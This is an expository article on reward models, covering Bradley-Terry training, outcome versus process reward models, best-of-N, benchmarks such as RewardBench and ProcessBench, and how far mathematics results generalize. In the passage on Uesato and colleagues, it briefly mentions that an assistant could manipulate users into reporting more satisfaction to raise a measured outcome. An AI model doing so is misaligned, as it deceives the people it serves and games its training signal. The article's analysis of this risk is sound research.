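# Reward model benchmarks and how far their results generalize across domains

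## Reward models and how they are scored

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use these scores to train a language model toward responses that score well and to choose among several answers a language model has already written. In both uses, the score replaces a human judgement that would be too slow or costly to collect every time, so errors in the scores carry over into the finished system.

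Researchers compare reward models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. Much of the evidence about how best to build a reward model comes from a single subject. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* that the case for one popular design rests largely on mathematics and closely related subjects, while some of the uses where a wrong answer does the most harm are in law and medicine. Whether a result from one domain (a subject or kind of task) holds in another has to be tested, and interpreting those tests takes some knowledge of how reward models work and what their scores measure.

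### Learning a score from preferences

Most reward models are modified language models. An ordinary language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To make a reward model, developers add a small final layer that outputs a single number, and they read that number at the last token of the response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this as the standard method.

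At first the number is meaningless. Training gives it a meaning through comparisons: a labeler, who may be a person or a second language model with suitable instructions, looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". The link between these choices and the scores is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that a judge's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

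P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

For the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", a reward model might score the chosen list 2.0 and the rejected list 1.0. The difference is 1, so the probability the model assigns to the labeler's choice is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the loss would rise to 1.31. Training adjusts the model in proportion to one minus that probability, so the wrongly ordered pair moves the scores about 2.7 times as much as the correctly ordered one.

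The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, this kind of training also does not determine how scores for different prompts compare. If a poem scores 3.1 and a tax answer scores 2.4, those scores do not show that the poem is the better response.

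### Best-of-N and RLHF

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N. A language model (the generator) writes N candidate answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the generator unchanged, but it takes N times as much computing as generating one answer, plus the computing for scoring. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) applied the method to GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and found that it significantly raised the share of problems solved. They called their reward models "verifiers", a name that much of the literature still uses.

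The other use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which changes the language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that later work took as its pattern. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3, a language model of the time, to imitate them.
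2. The contractors ranked sets of model outputs, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts.
3. The imitating model, now called the policy, wrote responses to fresh prompts. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm named PPO adjusted the policy so that high-scoring responses became more likely.

Each ranking covered four to nine responses, so one prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and according to Lambert's textbook, the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them into the data as if they were independent. The team therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their loss. Labelers preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the procedure had aligned the model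 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

A reward model can be good enough for best-of-N and still fail in RLHF. In best-of-N, it ranks responses from a generator that the scores don't change. In RLHF, training shifts the policy toward responses that score well, and the policy can end up producing responses unlike any that the labelers compared.

### Outcome or process, number or text

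When a question has a right answer, developers can train a reward model on correctness instead of preferences. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from one label per solution, which records whether the final answer is right, so solutions don't need to be paired. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the usual way to get the data, which is to sample several solutions to each training problem from a generator and mark each one correct or incorrect. The model outputs a probability p that the solution is correct, and the loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −log p for a correct solution and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one. An output of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the solution is right and 1.61 if it is wrong.

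Papers use the term "ORM" loosely. Some apply it to models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of one right and one wrong solution, which Lambert would class as ordinary preference reward models. A reader comparing two "ORM" results should check which loss each model was trained with.

A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on every step of a solution. The loss is again cross-entropy, now summed or averaged over the steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They trained only up to the first wrong step, because a later line of algebra may follow correctly from a false premise, which makes it hard to label as right or wrong.

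The case for labeling each step, despite the extra labor, is that a correct final answer can rest on bad reasoning, which an outcome label then rewards. However, outcome labels are clearer and much faster to collect, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Developers who want step labels without the human labor often generate them automatically. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) describe one such method in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*. A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if a continuation reaches the right answer. This measures whether the right answer is still within reach, so a wrong step can pass if a later continuation repairs it.

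The second division is between discriminative reward models, which return a score directly, and generative ones, which first write an assessment and then give a verdict. *RRC* (2026) still sorts the mainstream designs into these two groups. A generative model's score comes from the probabilities it assigns to the possible verdicts after writing its assessment. If it gives "Yes, correct" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Lee and colleagues average this score over 10 or 16 separately written assessments of the same solution. To get training text, they have an existing model write assessments and keep only those whose verdict matches the known label. People can inspect the written reasoning, but generative models are more expensive to train or run, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes for process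 reward models. Some teams skip the training and prompt a general language model to act as the judge.

Crossing the two divisions gives four types. The table follows the definitions of Lee and colleagues.

| Type | Label in training | Output | Score for a whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | Final answer right or wrong | One number | That number |
| Discriminative PRM | Each step right or wrong, up to the first error | One number per step | A combination of the step scores |
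| Generative ORM | Final answer right or wrong | An assessment, then one verdict | Probability of "Yes", averaged over several assessments |
| Generative PRM | Each step right or wrong, up to the first error | A verdict on each step, then one on the whole | Probability of a final "Yes", averaged over several assessments |

### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs a single score per solution, so a discriminative PRM needs a rule for combining its step scores. Suppose the PRM gives each step of a three-step solution a 0.9 probability of being correct. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.73, which can be read as the probability that every step is correct, provided each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps being correct. Taking the minimum gives 0.9, which rates the solution by its weakest step.

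The choice between the product and the minimum can change which solution ranks higher. Another three-step solution, with scores of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.99, has a product of 0.74 and a minimum of 0.75. It ranks just ahead of the first solution by product but well behind it by minimum. The product also falls as steps with scores below 1 are added. Three steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.86 and six to 0.74, although no single step is more doubtful, while the minimum stays at 0.95.

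The method of combining step scores has made little difference in practice. Lightman and colleagues, choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, got 78.2% of problems right with the product of the scores and 77.6% with the minimum. They acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions. Lee and colleagues tried the minimum, the product, the average and the last step's score alone, found only marginal differences, and chose the minimum.

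### Three measures

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of response pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a widely used benchmark that uses this measure. A reward model that assigns scores at random gets 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores does not matter, so 2.01 against 2.00 counts as much as 9 against 1. Some newer tests compare one good response with three bad ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%.

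*Best-of-N accuracy* is the share of problems on which the highest-scoring candidate has the right final answer. It is closer to actual use, but it depends on the generator as well as the reward model. If the generator produces at least one right answer on only 80% of the problems, no reward model can score above 80%. Choosing a candidate at random gives, on average, the generator's single-try accuracy. The same reward model can therefore look strong with one generator and weak with another. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to the measure partly for this reason in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark for finding errors in solutions.

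A best-of-N score also needs a comparison with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without using a reward model. Suppose five candidates have the final answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, and the correct answer is 15. Majority voting picks 12, while a reward model picks correctly if it scores either of the last two candidates highest. When the generator is usually right, voting is hard to beat, and a reward model that only matches it adds computation without improving accuracy.

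*First-error F1* applies to step-by-step checking. For each solution the model must either name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Zheng and colleagues compute accuracy separately on flawed solutions, where only the exact step counts, and on sound ones, and then take the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that is right on 40% of flawed solutions and 90% of sound ones has an F1 score of 2 × 0.40 × 0.90 / (0.40 + 0.90) = 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.65. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which stays close to the lower one, so a model can't score well by giving the same answer every time. A model that always reports "no error" is right on 0% of flawed solutions and 100% of sound ones, which gives an average of 0.50 but an F1 of zero.

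Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually combines precision and recall. Lee and colleagues report an F1 for deciding whether a ProcessBench solution as a whole is correct, so their figures are not comparable with first-error F1.

### What one benchmark item contains

A benchmark item has a prompt, one or more candidate responses, and a label recording which response is better or where the error is. The three parts often come from different sources.

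*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, includes a mathematics item in which the task is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. Of the four responses, all written by language models, one concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. The other three call it obtuse, two of them because they claim that 80° is greater than 90°. The mathematics prompts come from people's real conversations with chatbots. To find the right answers for these items, the team took the majority answer among many model responses and then checked every item by hand.

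Each item in ProcessBench has a single solution to a problem. In one example, the problem, taken from an existing test set, asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote the solution. Its first two steps correctly reduce 568° to 208°. The third claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and the label marks that step as the error. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labeled the solutions. Three of at most five annotators had to agree on each label, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions for which they did not.

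Other items are built differently, which affects what a score means. For factuality items, Malik and colleagues told some of the models generating responses to insert subtle errors, and accepted a label when two language models independently agreed on it. A high score on these items shows that a reward model agrees with those two judges and can catch planted errors, which may differ from the errors models make unprompted. For items that test whether a response obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter, a short program supplies the label, so there is little to dispute. Labels that record human taste are the least settled. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy on some older preference sets between 60% and 70%, because the people who labeled them disagreed with one another.

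### Why mathematics became the testing ground

In mathematics, a program can compare a final answer with the answer key, so outcome labels take almost no work to produce and best-of-N accuracy needs no human graders. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, or 930,000 in all, too many for experts to mark by hand. Mathematical solutions also break naturally into steps that a PRM can score.

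ProcessBench's annotators found a faulty step in 51.8% of the solutions with correct final answers on the hardest of its four problem sets, compared with 3.5% on grade-school problems. Checking answers is therefore a good proxy for checking reasoning only when the problems are easy. Where one step ends and the next begins also depends partly on formatting. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on its own line. Zheng and colleagues found that models broke their solutions into paragraphs so unevenly that they had another language model redo the breaks before the experts began annotating.

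Outside mathematics, researchers need other ways to check answers and label reasoning steps. The main test that Lee and colleagues use has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, so a program can still check the answers, but a random guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right. Hiring experts in every subject to label the steps would have been expensive, so the labels come from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels learns that model's mistakes as well as its correct judgements.

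## What mathematics experiments claimed about process supervision

Process supervision trains a model on step labels, as with a PRM, while outcome supervision trains it on final answers, as with an ORM. Two early papers compared them on mathematics problems and reached different conclusions. How far either conclusion generalizes depends first on the kind of claim it is used to support.

### Three kinds of claim

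A benchmark result can be offered in support of claims of very different breadth:

- *This reward model is good at X.* A particular trained model, for example, picks out correct solutions to school algebra problems.
- *This reward model is good in general.* The same trained model also judges chemistry answers, legal arguments and essays well.
- *Training method A beats training method B in general.* Reward models built with A tend to do better than those built with B, whatever the subject, the underlying language model or the training data.

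A claim about a training method needs a different experiment from a claim about a single reward model. Enough fresh algebra problems can show that a finished model is good at algebra, and items from many domains can show that it is good in general. But the model's score depends on its data, its base model and chance as well as on the training method. If someone trains one PRM and one ORM and the PRM scores higher, they know which of the two to use on those problems. To show that the step labels caused the difference, they would have to hold everything else fixed, and to show that step labels would have the same effect in law or medicine, they would have to repeat the experiment there.

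Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes comparing trained classifiers from comparing the algorithms that train them. A company selling an instrument that classifies blood cells needs the best classifier, which it can train once and test before shipping. A company selling an email program that learns each user's idea of junk mail needs the best learning algorithm, because the program will keep training new filters after the sale. Four sources of chance can mislead a comparison: the choice of test items, the choice of training items, randomness in the training procedure, and wrong labels. A larger test set doesn't reduce the error from the choice of training items or the randomness of training, so comparing algorithms requires training each one several times. Dietterich considers the question of which algorithm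 will do better on new domains perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in machine learning.

### School word problems: a near tie

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. They used only GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, because recruiting people who could judge reasoning steps was expensive. Every system started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

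The team measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that a system gets wrong. Reasoning error, which the paper calls trace error, is the share of solutions with at least one wrong step among those that reach the correct final answer. Human raters checked 200 such correct-answer solutions per system. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", doubled the six and answered 12. This solution counts only as a reasoning error because it contains a wrong step but its final answer is correct.

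The experiment used supervision in two places, first in training the policy. To train one policy from final answers, the team prompted the base model with five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. Another policy learned to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, which the paper treats as process supervision because the policy learns from each step.

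The experiments also compared an outcome reward model (ORM) with a process reward model (PRM). The ORM was trained on 96 sampled solutions per problem, labeled by an automatic answer check. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, which gave 9,856 step labels. At test time, each system generated 96 candidate solutions per problem and chose an answer by majority vote or weighted vote. The weighted vote adds up the reward model's scores for all candidates with the same final answer and selects the answer with the highest total.

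| Policy learned from | Answer chosen by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The policy trained on final answers got almost as many final answers right as the one trained on full solutions, with one to four tokens of labeling per problem instead of hundreds. However, its reasoning was clearly worse, and remained worse even with an outcome reward model (ORM).

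Those contrasts concern ways of training a policy, while the last two rows keep the policy the same and change only the reward model. In those rows, the PRM leads by 0.7 points on final answers, or about 9 problems out of 1,319, and by 0.9 points on reasoning, or about 2 solutions out of 200. The reasoning gap is smaller than the disagreement between raters, since the ORM's reasoning error is 0.6% if a solution counts as flawed only when both raters object and 8.3% if one objection is enough. The two reward models were also closely related, because the team had so few step labels that it started the PRM from the ORM's trained weights.

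An outcome reward model (ORM), trained only on final-answer labels, reduced reasoning errors from 11.4% to 4.4%. To understand why, Uesato and colleagues compared its step-by-step predictions with both sets of labels. The predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suggest that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than computing the answer internally and checking it, so the ORM learned to check steps. Consistent with this, when they trained the answer-only policy to score well under an ORM instead of rewarding right answers directly, its reasoning error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar effect in newer models. Training on outcomes alone can improve a model's ability to find wrong steps, with gains on ProcessBench across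 several model families, though the stability of the transfer depends on the starting model.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, and Uesato and colleagues warned against extending it to other domains. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards correct reasoning. In other domains, bad behavior can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant can manipulate users into reporting more satisfaction. Uesato and colleagues therefore expected process and outcome supervision to diverge more in other domains than they had on GSM8K. Their only test outside GSM8K used 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset drawn largely from competitions. Final-answer error rates ranged from 63.2% to 67.7%, with no pattern by type of supervision.

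### Competition problems: a clear lead

Lightman and colleagues studied this question using GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as the base for both the generator and the reward models. They published their step labels as PRM800K, a dataset covering about 12,000 problems. To get enough training data, they moved 4,500 problems from MATH's test set into training and evaluated on the remaining 500. They kept the generator fixed and compared the reward models by best-of-N.

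With 1,860 candidates per problem, the PRM got 78.2% of the problems right, the ORM 72.4% and majority voting 69.6%. The PRM's lead over the ORM was 29 problems out of 500, and it grew with the number of candidates.

That result compares two models whose training data differed in several ways. For the PRM, labelers mostly saw solutions that the current PRM scored highly despite a wrong final answer, because each had to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a later simulation, the team estimated that labeling solutions selected this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labeling randomly chosen ones. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set at least ten times larger than the PRM's and with no overlap. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the two training sets are not directly comparable, so the 5.8-point gap can't be credited to step labels alone.

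They therefore ran a second, controlled experiment with small models, whose pretraining had used roughly 200 times less computing than GPT-4's. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM stood in for the annotators. The team sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labeled the same solutions in three ways:

- the large PRM judged each step;
- the large PRM gave one verdict on the whole solution;
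- a program checked the final answer.

Nothing else differed between the three series of reward models, and the team repeated the training with three random seeds. In best-of-500 selection, the models trained on step labels performed best at every training set size. ORMs trained on the large PRM's judgments did noticeably better than those trained on answer checks, because the large PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

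This experiment is much better evidence for a claim about methods than the 78.2% is, and it isolates quite precisely what step labels add. Because the labels stop at the first mistake, both kinds of supervision give the same information about a correct solution, and process supervision adds only the location of the mistake in an incorrect one. The remaining limits are that a model supplied the labels and that every problem came from MATH.

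The choice of ORM baseline affects the size of the gap. Lightman and colleagues say that solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning, the main weakness of answer checking, are "arguably over-emphasized" in MATH, so the dataset may exaggerate how badly an ordinary ORM would do elsewhere. They consider the ORM trained on the large PRM's verdicts the more relevant baseline for domains where such solutions are rarer, but leave readers to decide. Uesato's team made nearly the opposite assumption, that wrong steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics, which makes it an easy subject for ORMs. Both can be true of their own datasets, since right answers with flawed reasoning were rare on ProcessBench's grade-school problems and common on its hardest ones. But the two teams had different expectations for other domains, and neither had tested them.

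### Why the two results disagree

The second paper used a far more capable base model, about eighty times as many human step labels, and competition problems instead of word problems. Any of these differences could have turned a near tie into a clear lead.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of supervision. This is plausible, because the ORM on GSM8K was trained on about 683,000 solutions (96 for each of 7,118 problems), while only 1,560 solutions had step labels. In the controlled experiment on MATH, which trained both kinds of reward model on the same number of solutions, the PRM led even with the smallest training sets. However, the PRM on GSM8K started from the ORM's weights, so it had already benefited from those 683,000 solutions. The near tie therefore shows that a small set of step labels added little to a well-trained ORM.

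A stronger base model is the least likely explanation, since the advantage on MATH also appeared in the small models.

The remaining possible explanation is the dataset. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Math-Shepherd* that an ORM works well on GSM8K because its problems are simpler and take fewer steps. Their experiments partly test this. They used the same procedure to train ORMs and PRMs for both datasets, labeling steps automatically by continuing each solution several times. They then used the reward models to select among 256 candidates from three generators. The table gives the share of problems solved with each reward model and the share of the ORM's errors that the PRM removed.

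| Generator | GSM8K, ORM to PRM | Errors removed | MATH, ORM to PRM | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 91.8% to 93.2% | 17% | 40.4% to 44.5% | 7% |
| LLemma-34B | 90.0% to 90.9% | 9% | 43.7% to 46.0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 92.6% to 93.3% | 9% | 45.3% to 47.0% | 3% |

Wang and colleagues compare the PRM's advantage in percentage points, and by that measure it is larger on MATH than on GSM8K for all three generators, but as a share of the remaining errors it is larger on GSM8K for all three. When an ORM already solves more than 90% of problems, a PRM can add only a few percentage points, so part of the apparent effect of difficulty may come from this ceiling. The base models also differed, since the reward models for GSM8K were trained from a 70-billion-parameter model and those for MATH from a different 34-billion-parameter model.

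Results within MATH also suggest that difficulty is not the full explanation. When Lightman and colleagues sorted their test problems by difficulty, the PRM outperformed the ORM at every level. Neither of the original papers ran a clean test, which would mean training both kinds of reward model from the same base model, on equal numbers of labeled solutions, and varying only the problems.

Theory also suggests that the gap, where it exists, isn't inherent in the labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, provided the training data cover the relevant behavior well enough. It concludes that any observed gap probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. The polynomial factor matters in practice, because if it were the square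 of the number of steps, a ten-step problem could need 100 times as much data. Still, the proof gives a reason to think that a better way of training ORMs could remove process supervision's lead on MATH.

### New exams in familiar subjects

Both later papers tested their reward models on exams outside the training data. Lightman and colleagues used recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school students take for college credit, and the AMC 10 and 12, two mathematics competitions. They used 100 candidate solutions per question.

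| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives 224 questions, but the rows of its table add up to 234. Weighting each exam's score by its question count in the table gives results within 0.3 points of all three overall figures, so 234 is probably right. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusions.

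The ORM scores slightly above majority voting across all the questions, but below it on each of the three AP exams (calculus, chemistry and physics). Its overall lead comes entirely from the AMC, which also accounts for most of the PRM's lead over majority voting, about 17 of 27 questions.

Only chemistry and physics take the test beyond mathematics, and they contribute 105 questions. Small counts like these call for a significance test, and one that Dietterich describes, McNemar's test, suits two models that answer the same questions. It uses only the questions on which exactly one model is right. If b is the number that only the PRM gets right and c the number that only the ORM gets right, the statistic is

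(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and two equally accurate models would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. In physics the PRM got 39 questions right and the ORM 35. The most favorable case for the PRM is b = 4 and c = 0, which gives 2.25, so the physics result alone could easily be chance. For physics and chemistry together the PRM's lead is about 11 questions. That passes the test if the ORM alone was right on no more than seven questions, a count the published percentages don't reveal. Over all 234 questions the lead is about 21, and it would take far more disagreement in the ORM's favor to explain that away.

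The exams support only limited generalization. The large PRM, trained on MATH, stayed ahead of the large ORM on new questions, including some in two neighboring sciences. But the questions have answers that a key can check, often reached by calculation, unlike a task such as weighing precedents in a legal case. The exams also involve the same two models as the 78.2% result, with the same mismatch in training data, so they add no controlled evidence about the methods.

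The exam test in *Math-Shepherd* was narrower. Wang and colleagues had LLemma-34B write 256 candidates for each of the 33 questions on a Hungarian national final exam worth 100 points. Selecting answers with the PRM scored 9 points higher than selecting them with the ORM, and both methods beat the generator alone. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward models generalize "to other domains", but the exam is in mathematics. A new exam in the same subject is a useful check that a model hasn't merely adapted to one dataset's style, but it can't show how the model does in another subject.

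Even within a single subject, a reward model can do worse on solutions from a new generator. When Wang and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to select among an open LLaMA model's solutions to MATH problems, it did worse than the PRM trained on their automatic labels. They attributed this partly to PRM800K's smaller size and partly to the fact that all of its solutions came from GPT-4. Good results on one generator's solutions therefore may not show that a reward model is good at judging mathematics in general.

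### A "negative alignment tax"

OpenAI's announcement of these experiments, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), made the most widely applicable claim about them. It argued that process supervision makes systems safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas outcome supervision may reward any route to the right answer. An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up to make a system safer. Because process supervision also improved performance, OpenAI said it had a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain".

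Even for mathematics, the experiments establish less than that sentence suggests. Its claim about performance rests on best-of-N selection. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the generator, so they didn't measure whether a policy trained with step rewards reasons more acceptably or solves more problems. Two other groups trained such policies and got different results. On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found 12.9% final-answer errors and 3.8% reasoning errors after training a policy against the PRM, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% against the ORM. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with each kind of reward. With the PRM it solved 84.1% of GSM8K problems and 33.0% of MATH problems, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% with the ORM.

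In the same announcement, OpenAI says it is unknown how broadly the results will generalize beyond mathematics. If they do generalize, it says, process supervision could offer "the best of both worlds", better performance and better alignment. Quoting the negative alignment tax as a general finding about process supervision leaves out that condition. Later work has tested process supervision in other subjects, including a comparison across 14 domains by Lee and colleagues.

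## Checking whether a test is too easy

When two reward models tie on a benchmark, they may be equally good, or the test may have been too easy to tell them apart. *Math-Shepherd* had this problem on GSM8K, where the ORM already solved more than 90% of the problems and the PRM had little room to improve on it. A reader should check whether the original test could have shown a difference before asking whether its result holds in law or medicine.

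Published tables usually contain enough information to check for three faults. The test may have no headroom, which is the gap between the current score and the best score the test allows. Guessing may earn a high score. The test may also contain a shortcut, a feature such as length that lets a model pick the right answer without judging whether it is correct.

### How much a reward model can add

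A best-of-N score can rise from the generator's average accuracy, which random choice achieves, to the share of problems with at least one right candidate, which papers call pass@N. The most that a reward model can add is the difference:

headroom = pass@N − average accuracy of a single candidate

Suppose a generator is right 97% of the time on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The headroom is at most 3 points, and usually less, because on some problems every candidate is wrong. With a pass@N of 98.5%, it is 1.5 points, or about 20 problems. Two reward models that recover half and four fifths of that headroom differ greatly in quality, but they score 97.75% and 98.2%, a gap of about six problems. By McNemar's test, that gap would be statistically significant only if the weaker reward model never succeeded where the stronger one failed. If the generator instead averaged 50% with a pass@N of 80%,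 reward models recovering the same fractions would score 65% and 74%, a gap of about 119 problems.

*AceMath* (2024), which introduced a family of mathematics models and accompanying reward models, reports the figures needed for this check. Its team collected 64 candidate solutions per problem from eight language models, drew eight of them at random, had each reward model choose one, and averaged the results over 100 such draws. The table shows results for three of the paper's seven test sets. MATH500 contains the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues kept for testing, and OlympiadBench has problems at the level of international olympiads.

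| Test set | Majority voting | Best reward model | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.2% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| MATH500 | 83.1% | 86.7% | 91.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 42.7% | 49.2% | 59.0% |

AceMath-72B-RM comes first on all three sets, beating voting by 1.0 point on GSM8K, 3.6 on MATH500 and 6.5 on OlympiadBench. These leads are 38%, 41% and 40% of the room for improvement that voting leaves, so the larger gains on harder problems mostly reflect greater headroom. Across all seven sets, the proportion varies more, from 16% to 49%. Limited headroom also reduces the differences between reward models. The eight that the team tested span 2.1 points on GSM8K and 12.6 on MATH500.

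Some of the eight generators in that pool are weak, and a single strong generator leaves less room to improve on a single answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used eight candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a specialist mathematics model from 2024. Pass@8 was 97.3% on GSM8K and 93.2% on MATH. *AceMath* reports that the same generator gets 95.9% and 85.9% with a single answer, so the headroom is roughly 1.4 and 7.3 points. (Those single answers were generated by always taking the most probable next token, which only approximates the average over sampled candidates.) Majority voting achieves part of that gain, with 96.0% and 88.6%. Three openly available PRMs, each tested with three rules for combining step scores, scored between 96.1% and 96.6% on GSM8K. On MATH, all nine results were below majority voting.

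In a more recent experiment, one test left almost no room for improvement. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that gives a language model a written evaluation procedure and a store of checklists and tools to use while judging. The system chose among ten GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model from 2024. At least one of the ten solutions was correct for 97.9% of the problems (pass@10), which is the highest score any judge could reach. The system scored 97.8%, and the same judge without the procedure scored 97.7%, so even a perfect reward model could have beaten the plain judge by only 0.2 points. On BigCodeBench, a programming test in the same experiment, the highest possible score was far above what either achieved.

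GSM8K is therefore of little use for comparing reward models unless the generator is deliberately weak. MATH still leaves a few points of room for improvement with the strongest generators in these experiments, and more accurate generators will leave less.

Pass@N can also overstate the headroom. On a four-option multiple-choice question, eight blind guesses include the right answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. With ten options, the probability is still 57%. *AceMath* reports a pass@8 of 96.2% on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a four-option exam. Many of those correct candidates may be lucky guesses with bad reasoning, and a reward model that judges the reasoning would have no basis for preferring them.

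### What extra wrong candidates do to a score

A different problem with pairwise accuracy is that random guessing scores 50%, so only half the scale is left to separate models that do better than chance, and good models get similar scores near the top. Benchmark designers can spread these scores out by adding more wrong candidates.

Suppose a reward model gives the right answer a higher score than a wrong one with probability p. Against k wrong answers, it has to win k comparisons. If its errors are independent, the probability of winning all of them is

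p × p × … × p = pᵏ

A reward model with 90% pairwise accuracy would pick the right answer out of four candidates 73% of the time, but the same model would pick it out of ten candidates 39% of the time.

The errors are correlated because every comparison involves the same right answer, and a right answer that gets a high score tends to beat all its rivals. A model that scores at random has p = 0.5, so the formula pᵏ predicts 12.5% accuracy against three wrong answers, but choosing at random among four answers gives 25%. Let F(s) be the chance that a wrong answer scores below s, where s is the score of the right answer. Pairwise accuracy is the average of F(s), while accuracy against k independently drawn wrong answers is the average of F(s)ᵏ. The average of a kth power is never less than the kth power of the average, so pᵏ is a lower bound, provided that the wrong answers are of the same kind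 in both tests. Uneven difficulty among the prompts raises the true accuracy for the same reason.

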